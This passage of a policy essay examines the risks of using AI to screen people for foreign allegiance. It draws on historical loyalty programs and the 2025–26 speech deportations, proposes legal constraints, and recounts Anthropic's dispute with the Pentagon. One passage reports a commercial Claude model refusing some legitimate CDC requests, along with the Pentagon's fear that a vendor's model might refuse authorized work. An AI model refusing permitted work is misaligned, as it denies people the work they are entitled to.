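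Even a model that read every document perfectly would make the errors that follow from the base rate. Suppose 2,000 people in a population of a million have a hidden tie to a foreign military, and they include 5 of the 10 agents. The model would find all 2,000, of whom 1,995 would be innocent of spying, and it would miss the five agents who had no such tie. Investigators would need other evidence to tell the agents from the rest, such as a payment or a stolen file, and in most cases the records would not contain any.

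## From a flag to a penalty: hearings, secret evidence and spread to dissent

In many programs, officials penalized people they had flagged without first gathering evidence that would distinguish an agent from an innocent person with similar ties.

A judgment of disloyalty could also lead to several penalties. The legal historian Eric Muller told UNC Press that during the Second World War, a Japanese American whom officials judged disloyal could be moved to a harsher camp, lose any chance to leave for a job inland, be excluded from sensitive war work and later be banned from returning to the West Coast.

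### Held until cleared

After the September 11 attacks, the U.S. government detained 762 non-citizens on immigration charges in connection with the investigation. Many had overstayed visas, and in normal times some could have been released on bail. The Justice Department instead opposed bail for all of them until the FBI cleared them of links to terrorism.

This policy reversed the burden of proof by requiring the FBI to find a reason to release someone instead of a reason to hold them. The detainees could do little to clear themselves, because the formal charge concerned a visa and nobody had accused them of anything specific related to terrorism.

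The department's inspector general criticized the policy in *The September 11 Detainees* (2003). The FBI took 80 days on average to clear a detainee and cleared fewer than 3 percent within three weeks. If that average held for all 762 detainees, they spent a combined total of about 167 years in detention before the FBI cleared them. In New York, agents made little attempt to separate real suspects from people they had met by chance. Police there stopped three men who had plans of a school in their car. Their employer confirmed they were doing construction work at the school, but the authorities detained them anyway.

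Officials feared a second attack, and the inspector general accepted that they were working under enormous pressure. These are good reasons to check people quickly, but they do little to justify leaving their cases unexamined for weeks. No court has convicted any of the 762 detainees of taking part in the attacks.

### Informants without names

Dorothy Bailey, an American citizen, trained staff at the U.S. Employment Service. Under President Truman's loyalty program, officials accused her of belonging to the Communist Party. She denied it and produced witnesses and dozens of affidavits. Nobody testified against her, but the loyalty board had FBI reports from unnamed informants, and she lost her job.

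Her lawyer asked whether the informants had been active in her union, which could have given them a motive to harm her. Seth Richardson, the board's chairman, replied that he did not have "the slightest knowledge" of who they were. He accepted the FBI's assurance that five or six of them were reliable, but the board could not tell whether they were all repeating the same rumor.

In 1950 an appeals court upheld Bailey's dismissal, reasoning that nobody has a constitutional right to a government job, but it struck down her three-year ban from government work. The Supreme Court split four to four in 1951, which left that ruling in place.

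The FBI had a serious reason for secrecy, since an informant inside the Communist Party would be useless once exposed. But secrecy also protected informants who were mistaken or lying. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an aviation executive who had lost his clearance over confidential reports. It held that officials could not take away a person's livelihood based on such reports unless the president or Congress had explicitly authorized it.

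### What officials kept from the courts

Gordon Hirabayashi and Fred Korematsu, both American citizens, were convicted of defying the wartime orders against people of Japanese ancestry. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 1943 and 1944, partly because it accepted the military's judgment of the danger.

Government lawyers knew of evidence against that judgment. Naval intelligence favored judging people individually, and in 1943 Edward Ennis of the Justice Department warned the solicitor general that leaving this view out of the government's brief might amount to suppressing evidence. The brief still left it out. The next year Ennis and a colleague tried to tell the Court that their department had information contradicting General DeWitt's claims about signals to enemy ships. The War Department objected, and the final brief did not disclose the contradiction.

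The government also argued that the Army did not have time to examine people one by one. DeWitt had given a different reason in the first version of his official report, where he wrote that nobody could separate the loyal from the disloyal, no matter how much time they had. The War Department had him change the passage and burned copies of the original.

One copy survived, and the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found it decades later. A federal judge vacated Korematsu's conviction in 1983, and an appeals court ruled for Hirabayashi in 1987. These rulings do not show that the justices would have decided differently with all the evidence, but three of them had dissented in Korematsu's case even without it.

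George Ochikubo, a dentist and American citizen, challenged the Army's later decision that he was too dangerous to return to the West Coast. Muller finds that military witnesses lied under oath at the trial to win a ruling that the Army had almost unlimited power to exclude citizens. The judge rejected Ochikubo's challenge.

Two other people had filed similar challenges. Muller told UNC Press that one was the widow of a soldier awarded a Purple Heart and the other was an honorably discharged veteran. The government let both go home, which ended their cases, so it avoided a ruling on two people a judge would have found very hard to call disloyal.

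### Lists that outlived their orders

Before the United States entered World War II, the FBI began listing citizens and non-citizens it might detain in an emergency and rating how dangerous they were. In July 1943 Attorney General Francis Biddle ordered the bureau to stop using the ratings. He called the system "inherently unreliable" and objected that nobody could judge how dangerous a person was without considering the time and circumstances. He also found no legal authority for keeping such a list of citizens.

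The following month J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, told his agents to rename the list the Security Index and keep its existence confidential. The public learned the details in the 1970s from a Senate investigation. By then the FBI had moved names to an "Administrative Index," which it did when Congress repealed a law on emergency detention in 1971.

Biddle's order failed because the person he was correcting also controlled the files. Anyone who later consulted the index could rely on a rating without seeing that the attorney general had rejected it.

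### What independent review changed

Hoover had also helped plan the Palmer Raids, in which federal agents arrested thousands of suspected radicals in late 1919 and early 1920. The government wanted to deport the non-citizens among them, mostly for belonging to Communist organizations. But the Labor Department decided whom to deport, and in March 1920 Louis Post, its assistant secretary, took charge of the cases.

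Post required evidence that a person had knowingly joined a banned organization. Some people had belonged to Socialist groups that moved all their members into the new Communist Party without asking each one. Post also disregarded evidence that agents had obtained illegally and statements they had taken from people without lawyers. By April he had decided about 1,600 cases and canceled the warrants in more than 70 percent of them.

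If Post applied the law correctly, at most three in ten of those warrants were justified. That figure measures how often agents had proved a membership that allowed deportation. The share of detainees planning violence was probably much lower, because most party members were not planning any. Attorney General Palmer's supporters thought Post was far too lenient, and some members of Congress tried to impeach him but gave up after he testified.

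Reversal rates are hard to compare because they depend on which cases reach the reviewer. Post examined warrants whether or not the person had a good lawyer, so his figure is a fairly direct test of the agents' work. A court usually hears only from people who can afford to sue and have a strong case, which raises the reversal rate. The government can lower it by settling its weakest cases, as the Army did with two of the three people who challenged its exclusion orders.

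In December 1944, 29 months after Mitsuye Endo filed her petition, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not detain a citizen it conceded was loyal. While the case was pending, officials offered to release her if she stayed away from the West Coast. She refused and remained in camp, partly because accepting might have ended the case.

The day before the ruling, the Army announced that it was lifting the general ban on Japanese Americans returning to the coast. The case probably influenced the timing. But the justices based their decision on the limits of the agency's authority and avoided the constitutional question. An agency could also easily get around the ruling and keep detaining people by not conceding that they were loyal.

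### Deporting non-citizens for speech

The search for foreign sympathies spread to political opinion in 2025. An executive order that January called for making sure that foreigners in the United States did not hold "hostile attitudes" toward its government, culture or founding principles. In March, Homeland Security officials began investigating whether non-citizens who had protested against Israel's war in Gaza supported Hamas, a Palestinian armed group that the United States lists as a terrorist organization. Hamas is not a state, but the reasoning was similar to that used in screening for foreign allegiance.

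The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued, and the trial showed how the process worked. The judge's decision, *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), describes how officials told analysts to go through more than 5,000 names on the website of Canary Mission, a private group that lists people it accuses of hating Israel, Jews or the United States. The agency took analysts off counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other work to do it. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 percent of the names. Their chief said they had limited the reports to people involved in protests because there were so many names.

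Each office left it to the next to judge whether someone had supported terrorism. The analysts' chief testified that his staff looked for signs of such support but did not decide whether something counted as support. Officials then wrote letters referring people to the State Department. According to AAUP's appeal brief (2026), these letters repeated unverified accusations as fact, and the official responsible for sending them approved every one he received. The evidence in the referrals suggests that nobody was seriously checking them, although his approving every letter could, on its own, also mean that every referral was sound.

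Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish student at Tufts University, had co-written an opinion article criticizing the university's response to student demands over Israel. A State Department memo recommended revoking her visa but acknowledged that Homeland Security had supplied no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported terrorism. John Armstrong, the senior consular official, wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation. Agents, most of them masked, arrested her on the street.

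Armstrong had no formal guidance on what counted as antisemitism or support for terrorism. He testified that calling Israel an apartheid state or calling for divestment from it could be grounds for deportation. He also considered criticism of the Trump administration's Israel policy relevant, which meant officials were by then treating disagreement with the American government as a sign of sympathy for its enemies.

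The government mainly argued that a visa is a privilege. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government should be able to revoke a visa if it learned something that would have led it to refuse one. He said the targets belonged to a movement that had vandalized campuses and occupied buildings. There was some evidence of misconduct in one of the five cases examined at trial, since police had charged Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident, with trespass and other offenses at a demonstration. Armstrong said mistakes could lead to another Boston bombing or September 11.

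Government lawyers argued that the First Amendment applies only partly to non-citizens, The Harvard Crimson reported. They also denied at trial that there was any policy of deporting people for their views, according to Reason. The law lets the secretary of state deport someone over lawful beliefs or statements if the secretary personally determines that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. But officials had used the power only a handful of times before 2025, and Young found no evidence that they had ever used it over speech inside the United States.

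Young ruled on September 30, 2025, that non-citizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. He found that officials had targeted a few people to frighten others into silence. In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, but refused the injunction the professors wanted. Instead, he let certain members of the two associations challenge changes to their immigration status, a remedy that GBH (2026), a Boston broadcaster, described as protection from retribution. According to the AAUP, the order required the government to justify such changes with clear and convincing evidence.

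An appeals court suspended that protection in April 2026. The professors had not asked for that protection and did not oppose the suspension. The government had not asked the court to suspend the rest of the order, and the appeal is awaiting a date for oral argument, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. The institute, which represents the professors, argues in its statement on the appeal that they need an injunction because the government still claims it may use the same powers against the same kind of speech.

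A second judge, Noël Wise in California, ruled for Stanford University's student newspaper in August 2026 and struck down parts of the deportation provisions, according to the Associated Press' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026). *Trump Administration appeals Stanford Daily lawsuit victory* (Xu, 2026) reported the government's appeal in October. The Ninth Circuit has agreed to expedite the appeal, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal*.

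The range of targets has widened. Wise cited retaliation against people who criticized the conservative activist Charlie Kirk after his assassination. The AAUP reports that the administration has used the same legal arguments against non-citizens who criticized social media companies or foreign candidates it favors.

Some European governments have considered extending such penalties to their own citizens. Freedom House reported in 2025 that German politicians were negotiating a law to revoke the citizenship of people they considered extremists, antisemites or supporters of terrorism. A new Hungarian law allowed the government to suspend the citizenship of some dual nationals who acted "in the interest of foreign powers."

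### The foreign-agent warning of September 2026

On September 16, 2026, the Justice Department warned that citizens and non-citizens could face prosecution for acting as undeclared foreign agents. It cited the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work for a foreign government, party, company or individual to register and disclose that work. It also cited Section 951, which makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors mostly use Section 951 in cases that resemble spying.

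The department said the laws help stop foreign governments from using hidden agents and secret funding to influence public debate illegally, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. Its announcement, Wiley notes, also acknowledged First Amendment protections. Disclosure is a reasonable aim, since people can judge a political message better if they know who paid for it.

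Critics were more worried about the wording. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, reports that the warning covered people who further the "propaganda or other goals" of a foreign power, including through public demonstrations. Two days before the warning, President Trump had alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centers that pleased only China, and had warned "Traitors" to beware. Klippenstein concludes that the government was threatening ordinary opponents of AI, though he acknowledges that the warning named no particular protests. Aaron and Hickey (2026), in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, describe the announcement as unusual.

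The government did have a particular suspicion. In June, Senator Tom Cotton had asked the department to investigate whether China was behind a network of American nonprofits that opposed data centers, citing their funding by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. The same month, *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) reported, based on an unnamed source, that a grand jury was investigating a former technology executive who funds left-wing activism, apparently Singham.

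Tracing a suspected funder's money is an ordinary investigation, but treating opposition to data centers as a sign of foreign direction would be a very poor screen. Suppose 40 percent of Americans oppose a data center near their homes, and so does every secret Chinese agent. Agents would then be only 2.5 times as likely as everyone else to oppose one. If one person in 100,000 were an agent, only about one opponent in 40,000 would be an agent.

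The statutes require more than a shared goal. A person is a foreign agent under FARA only if they act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control, and Section 951 requires agreement to act under a foreign government's direction or control. In 1951 prosecutors tried the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, an American citizen, for failing to register after his organization circulated a petition against nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union also supported. The judge acquitted him because the government had not proved that the organization was acting as a foreign group's agent.

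### People who fell silent

Officials can discourage many more people than they penalize. At the AAUP trial, Nadje Al-Ali, a Brown University professor and permanent resident, testified that she had stopped attending protests, turned down a public leadership role and given up research projects related to Palestine. Bernhard Nickel, a non-citizen professor at Harvard, stopped writing for the public and canceled a trip to see his terminally ill brother. Megan Hyska, another non-citizen professor, withheld an article criticizing the Trump administration after seeing Öztürk's arrest, so the fear had spread beyond speech about Israel.

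The professors' lawyers chose these witnesses, so their testimony can't show how common such decisions were. But Young had refused to let witnesses testify anonymously, which gave the most frightened people a strong reason not to appear. The Middle East Studies Association also expected to end the year with about 10 percent fewer members than it had forecast, and the policy was probably one reason.

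Similarly, non-citizen student journalists at Stanford resigned, refused assignments and asked editors to remove published articles, according to the Associated Press. This also affected citizens, who could no longer read what those journalists would have written.

Evidence about public service is weaker because nobody recorded why federal employees resigned during Truman's loyalty investigations, and the program's records do not include people it deterred from applying for government jobs.

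## Constraints an AI screening system should carry

A government has to decide whether to screen citizens for allegiance at all before it asks how to constrain the screening. Some critics would prohibit it, some would allow it for narrow purposes, and some would leave the decision to officials in an emergency.

### Whether to allow it

Civil liberties groups come closest to calling for prohibition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes any use of generative AI for mass government surveillance. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) told a House subcommittee on the EFF's behalf that people used to be protected because following them was expensive, and that AI removes this protection. He also argued that secrecy keeps the public and lawmakers from learning when a model makes mistakes. His second argument is stronger for allegiance screening,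 where errors are hard to detect even without secrecy. But a complete ban would also stop an agency from using software to check whether someone with access to nuclear secrets had hidden payments from a foreign army. Officials would still make such checks by hand, and they would also make errors.

The best argument for narrow use of AI screening is that the alternative is often a blanket ban. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). That rule covered only non-citizens and treated them all alike. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), Khawam and Schnabel propose that American AI companies vet foreign researchers according to risk instead of excluding them.

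Justice Haas argued for wide discretion in her dissent from the German Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 ruling on the search for sleepers. She said that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before the police may act, and that a search is useless if they have to wait until the danger is present. She considered the intrusion minor, because the state already held much of the data and nobody looked at people individually until the list was short. She also thought people are freer when the state protects them from fear.

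Her sliding scale leaves out the chance that the search will work. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and a screen has a 2 percent chance of preventing it. The screen then saves 0.2 lives on average, which might justify spending an hour on the file of each of 10,000 flagged people. It could not justify detaining them all for a month, a total of more than 800 years in detention. So an emergency that justifies checking people may not justify penalizing them.

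The arithmetic supports a ban on searching whole populations and on any selection by ancestry. There is a reasonable case for narrow screening where a known danger threatens a particular place and the people screened have access to that place. The constraints below are for that kind of screening and should protect citizens and non-citizens alike. Their numbers are proposals, and a legislature could choose others.

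### A specific danger

General alarm set off most past sweeps. The German Federal Constitutional Court's ruling offers the most fully reasoned alternative trigger. The state's police law required a "present danger," and lower courts had found one in the mere possibility of terrorist attacks. The Constitutional Court held, by six votes to two, that the police need a specific danger, meaning facts that make harm sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. The general threat since September 11 did not qualify, and neither would foreign policy tensions.

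The court did not require an attack to be imminent, because a search this slow would then usually come too late. A lasting danger from sleepers could be enough if specific facts supported it. The court also accepted that a search can be a suitable method even if it covers many people and produces useful intelligence in only a few cases, so the failure to find any sleepers did not decide the case.

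A rule for AI screening could follow the same test:

> A judge may authorize a screen only if stated facts make a particular attack or act of espionage likely in the foreseeable future and connect it to the people on the list.

A decoded message showing that an unnamed engineer at a certain laboratory is passing designs to a foreign country would justify screening that laboratory's engineers, but not every resident born in that foreign country.

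The drawback is that a government could not screen for agents it has no sign of, and Haas would object that these are the most dangerous ones. But screens have a poor record of finding them, and investigators could still follow individual leads, which is how the FBI found Judith Coplon and James Fondren.

### A closed list of conduct

Loyalty boards counted friendships, and the Xinjiang platform counts electricity use. An open-ended set of criteria lets officials add whatever worries them that month. A language model makes this easier, since an official can simply ask it to note "anything concerning" in a file. A closed list would prevent that:

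The system may count only four acts against a person: knowingly hiding foreign government money or a foreign government post on a form that clearly asks about it, copying secrets without a work reason, knowingly using false identity papers, and lying about a meeting with a foreign intelligence officer. For every flag, the system must state which act it found and cite the record that shows it.

A requirement that the person knew about the foreign tie would have protected the Taiwanese sailor whose mother applied for his Chinese identity card. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen of hiding affiliations that his grant form did not ask for, and a requirement that the form ask a clear question would have protected him.

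Some agents would get through because they do none of these things, or do something nobody thought to list. A published list would also tell agents what to avoid, and officials might object to it for that reason, but an agent who stops copying secrets to pass the screen is much less useful to the foreign government. The legislature could add an item later, but only after public debate and only for future screens.

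### Ancestry and its proxies

Software can infer people's ancestry from other fields in a database even after the ancestry field is deleted. Suppose a minority makes up 10,000 of a million people. Eighty percent of the minority have one of a set of typical surnames, as do 0.2 percent of everyone else. Half the minority phone a certain country every month, as do 0.5 percent of other people. If the two signs are independent within each group, 4,000 members of the minority and only about 10 of the other 990,000 people have both. Software could use surnames and phone records to pick out those 4,000 people almost without error.

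A classifier trained on past investigations of a minority will give weight to surnames and phone calls, even if no one intends it to, because they predict who was investigated. Language models can also infer ancestry from looser evidence. Guariglia gives the example of a model that infers a person's tie to a mosque from visits to the mosque's website, reactions to its posts and the location of the person's phone during services.

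The closed list would keep surnames and phone calls out of the score, but a language model that reads a file still sees the name on it. Officials could also check one group's forms more thoroughly than another's, as investigators did in the China Initiative. The ban therefore has to cover results as well as inputs:

Descent, birthplace, nationality and religion must not affect, directly or through other data, who goes on the list, how closely anyone is checked or what score they get. Among people with the same listed conduct, the system must not flag any ancestry group more than 1.1 times as often as everyone else.

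An auditor needs to know people's ancestry to test whether the system is biased by it, so a separate body would have to hold that information where the screening agency cannot use it.

This ban on profiling has a drawback if agents are concentrated in one group, because testing only that group would make each flag more likely to be correct. But officials seldom have trustworthy evidence of where the agents are, and testing one group misses every agent outside it.

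The rule need not change ordinary interviews for the most sensitive posts. An interviewer could still ask applicants about relatives abroad whom a foreign government might threaten, and the applicants could explain, but software could not add points to an applicant's score for having such relatives.

### One step of contacts

Contact chaining adds people faster than it adds evidence. In the earlier example with 75 contacts per person, nearly everyone on the list came from the third hop.

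Software may list a person's direct contacts only after a judge has found, based on specific facts, that the person is probably working for a foreign power. Listing a contact's own contacts requires a new order, based on facts about that contact other than their link to the first person.

In that example, this rule shortens the list to 75 people. It also leaves out six of the nine accomplices, which is a serious loss if the government has to act within days. Intelligence officers would add that real networks use go-betweens to keep their members a step apart. But the list still contains three accomplices, and evidence against any of them would let investigators move outward again, following evidence at each step instead of searching the contacts of hundreds of thousands of strangers.

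### A limit on false positives

Agencies have rarely said in advance how many innocent people they were willing to flag. The formula for precision can be rearranged to give the highest false positive rate, f, that a chosen precision, π, allows:

f = ps(1 − π) / (π(1 − p))

Suppose 10 people in a million are agents, the screen detects 90 percent of them, and the legislature wants at least one flag in 20 to be correct. The false positive rate can then be at most about 0.017 percent, or 171 innocent people in the million, compared with 10,000 in the earlier example.

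The agency will not know how many agents there are, so the rule should limit something it can count:

Before screening begins, the agency must publish the maximum number of people it may flag and the estimates used to set that number. If the agency reaches the limit, it must stop screening until a judge has reviewed a random sample of the flags.

In this example the limit would be 180 flags. If the agency had overestimated the number of agents, more of the flags would be wrong, but the total would still be at most 180.

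A stricter threshold misses more agents, as in the National Research Council's polygraph example. A judge can let the screen continue if the sampled flags hold up, so the rule does not require officials to ignore the 181st suspect because of an arbitrary number. They could fairly object if it did. If the sampled flags do not hold up, the 181st flag was probably wrong too.

### Flags as leads, and a hearing before any penalty

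With the 2025 gang scoring form and the Xinjiang platform, the output of a screen largely took the place of evidence.

No official may penalize anyone because of a flag or a score. Before imposing a penalty, a named official must find evidence in the original records that would justify it without the flag.

This makes every case slower, and someone dangerous could do harm in the meantime. It is also easy for officials to comply without real scrutiny. Guariglia warns that they "rubber-stamp" AI conclusions for lack of time or interest, and Wilson and colleagues found in a hiring experiment that people tend to follow a biased adviser. It would help if the official examined the records and wrote down a view before seeing the score. The limit on flags would also help, since an official can read 10 cases but not 1,000.

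Evidence that satisfies an official may still have an innocent explanation that only the accused person knows. The next rule would give that person a chance to provide it:

Before any penalty, the person must receive the allegations, the records behind them, and a hearing by someone independent of the agency. In an emergency, officials may suspend the person's access to secrets for up to 14 days, with full pay.

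Officials who need to detain someone at once could use ordinary criminal law, which requires evidence of a crime and brings the person before a judge.

Disclosing the evidence against a person may expose an informant or warn a real agent. Governments have long argued that they cannot hold fair hearings on secret evidence. Britain partly solves this problem in some cases by letting a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, see the evidence and argue for the person. The advocate can discuss the secret material with the person only in very limited ways, so the person should at least get a summary detailed enough to answer. If the government cannot safely provide one, it can drop the penalty and keep the evidence secret.

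People also need to know that a screen took place. The Moroccan student who won the German case could sue because the order authorizing the search had become public, though the law did not require publication. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that people would otherwise have learned of the search only if the police notified them individually. A government should publish every order, after a delay if necessary.

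### Deletion, an end date and no reuse

Governments have repeatedly used screening records against people who had earlier been cleared. British police used the tribunals' records to find refugees the tribunals had left free, and Eisenhower's officials reopened cases that Truman's boards had closed.

Within 30 days of clearing someone, the agency must delete that person's file and score, and have every other agency that received a copy do the same. It may not train a model on the data.

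The last sentence is needed because deleting a record does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Large deletions are practical. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the authorities deleted more than 5.2 million records that did not match the sleeper profile within about ten weeks of the court's order.

If officials clear a real agent by mistake and delete the records, they have to start again when new evidence appears. Deletion also destroys evidence of the agency's own errors. A court could preserve that evidence by keeping a sealed copy of the records for a few years, open only to auditors and the person concerned.

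Programs also outlast their reasons, as the Army's ban on Japanese Americans returning to the West Coast did.

> Authority to run a screen ends after 180 days. The legislature may renew it only by a recorded vote, after a judge finds that current facts show a specific danger and the agency publishes how many people it flagged, penalized and cleared.

A fixed end date might interrupt a search just as it begins to work, or encourage a foreign agent to wait until it passes. Legislatures also tend to renew emergency powers out of habit, so an end date is probably one of the weaker constraints. It would at least require officials to produce figures that most past programs never published.

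The last rule concerns other uses of the system, because software built to find undisclosed foreign money needs few changes to find people who attended a protest.

> The agency may use the data, the scores and the software only against the danger named in the order. A judge may make an exception for evidence of a threat to someone's life.

A system that screens for foreign allegiance should ignore evidence of unrelated offenses, such as tax fraud or an expired visa. If its findings can also lead to a deportation or a tax bill, officials have a reason to keep it running when there are no spies to find, and people have a reason to hide harmless information from it. Many voters would find this restriction absurd, and some guilty people would benefit from it.

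### What current law requires

The broadest AI laws exclude national security. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a personality profile, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A police force that used the same software for ordinary crime would have to obey the Act. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI lets countries exempt activities that protect national security, as long as they respect international human rights law. National constitutions still apply, so German police remain bound by the 2006 ruling.

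The closest American equivalent to the list above was the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibited agencies from using AI to profile people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, or to disadvantage them unlawfully because of national origin or religion. It presumed that AI was "high-impact" if it significantly influenced whether someone was classified as a national security threat to inform decisions about their liberty, job or immigration status. Before using such a system, an agency had to test it in realistic conditions, check whether it performed differently across demographic groups, and guard against staff relying on it too much.

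Those requirements were useful, but their wording left agencies a lot of discretion. "Solely" allowed an agency to combine a person's speech with one other fact, and the prohibitions covered only what officials intended. The framework required independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable," and its general requirements for high-impact systems set no limit on false positives and gave the person flagged no hearing. Its terms also barred anyone from enforcing it in court.

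In June 2026 President Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum behind the framework. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded it "and associated guidance," which would include the framework. The new memorandum prohibits national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It also ordered a new AI governance policy within 90 days, along with a classified annex. Nobody can enforce this memorandum in court either.

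Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts the national security memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance among several new restraints. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, calls the memorandum's treatment of rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC has the better argument on allegiance screening, because the ban prohibits only what is already illegal, and much surveillance is legal. MLex (2026) quotes a brief in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups argue that agencies "lawfully" collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it. The House voted 219 to 199 in 2024 to restrict such purchases, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was still urging Congress to enact the bill two years later.

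The Privacy Act of 1974 covers citizens and permanent residents, but not students or workers on visas. It generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorized law enforcement. In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to check, for example, who is entitled to benefits. Before cutting off a payment, an agency must generally verify the match independently, notify the person and allow time for a reply. This is very close to treating flags as leads and giving people a hearing. But Congress exempted matches done for foreign counterintelligence and for security clearance checks, so a person can have less protection when a wrong match leads to an accusation of disloyalty than when it threatens a welfare payment.

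The Constitution only partly limits screening by ancestry. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that *Korematsu*, its 1944 decision upholding the removal of Japanese Americans, was "gravely wrong the day it was decided," and that the president has no authority to force citizens into camps solely and explicitly because of race. The same decision upheld a ban on entry by many nationals of several countries, most of them Muslim-majority. The ban applied to non-citizens abroad, and the Court accepted the government's security reasons because the order did not mention religion. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority was repeating the logic of *Korematsu*. Courts would now almost certainly strike down an explicit order to detain citizens by race, but they might allow a screen that reached the same people through proxies.

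### Anthropic's refusal

With so few legal limits, one of the clearest restrictions on domestic AI surveillance came from a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

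Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also thought its model Claude might collect more information about Americans than users intended. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. At a meeting on February 24 he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon's vendors would never hold "veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without the company's restrictions.

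Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

Two courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes. In August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process before imposing the penalty. The judge noted that the Pentagon had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before declaring it a threat. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that the ruling left open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are protected speech.

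In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California court had found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to its models once they were running in a national security system. That finding does not fully answer Katsas's concern, since the company still designs the models, but the California judge also found no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage them.

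On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

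### Whether a company should hold a veto

Anthropic's restriction would have been a weak barrier to allegiance screening even if the Pentagon had accepted it. It was only a contractual promise that the company could not enforce technically, and the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The restriction protected only Americans, so it would not have covered the screening of foreign students. Lawyers could also dispute whether checking 27,000 research awards amounts to mass surveillance.

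Other suppliers were also available, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute, said its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. But those terms allowed all lawful uses, so how much they protect anyone depends on what the law allows.

The government's best argument is that elected officials and the people they appoint should decide how to defend the country, and that software must not fail them in a crisis. A model's restrictions can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The June memorandum accordingly requires that no company be able to block, disable or secretly change an AI system that national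 security staff depend on. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

Declining a job is different from sabotaging it. A company that states its limits before signing lets the government decide whether to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The developer may also know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable. A hidden way for the company to disable a system during a war would be much harder to defend. Companies should be free to refuse a use openly, and governments should be able to rely on what they have bought.

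The public should not have to rely on that refusal. EFF supported Anthropic in court but objects to leaving privacy to "the whims of private companies," which can change their terms in private negotiations or lose the contract to a less careful competitor. A government can also give a company orders, as the Commerce Department did when it told Anthropic to cut off users by nationality. A statute could apply the same limits to every supplier and to models the government builds itself, and let the people flagged enforce those limits in court.

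## How the constraints could be checked

A legal limit on screening achieves little if only the screening agency can tell whether it complies. Outsiders could check some of the proposed limits quite precisely, such as the rule that a person's name must not change their score, but there is no practical way to check whether a screen catches most real agents.

### Testing the model

Auditors can look for bias without using any real person's data, by submitting pairs of invented files that differ only in name, birthplace or religion. They need the exact model, instructions and threshold the agency uses, and a way to run thousands of files without anyone acting on the results.

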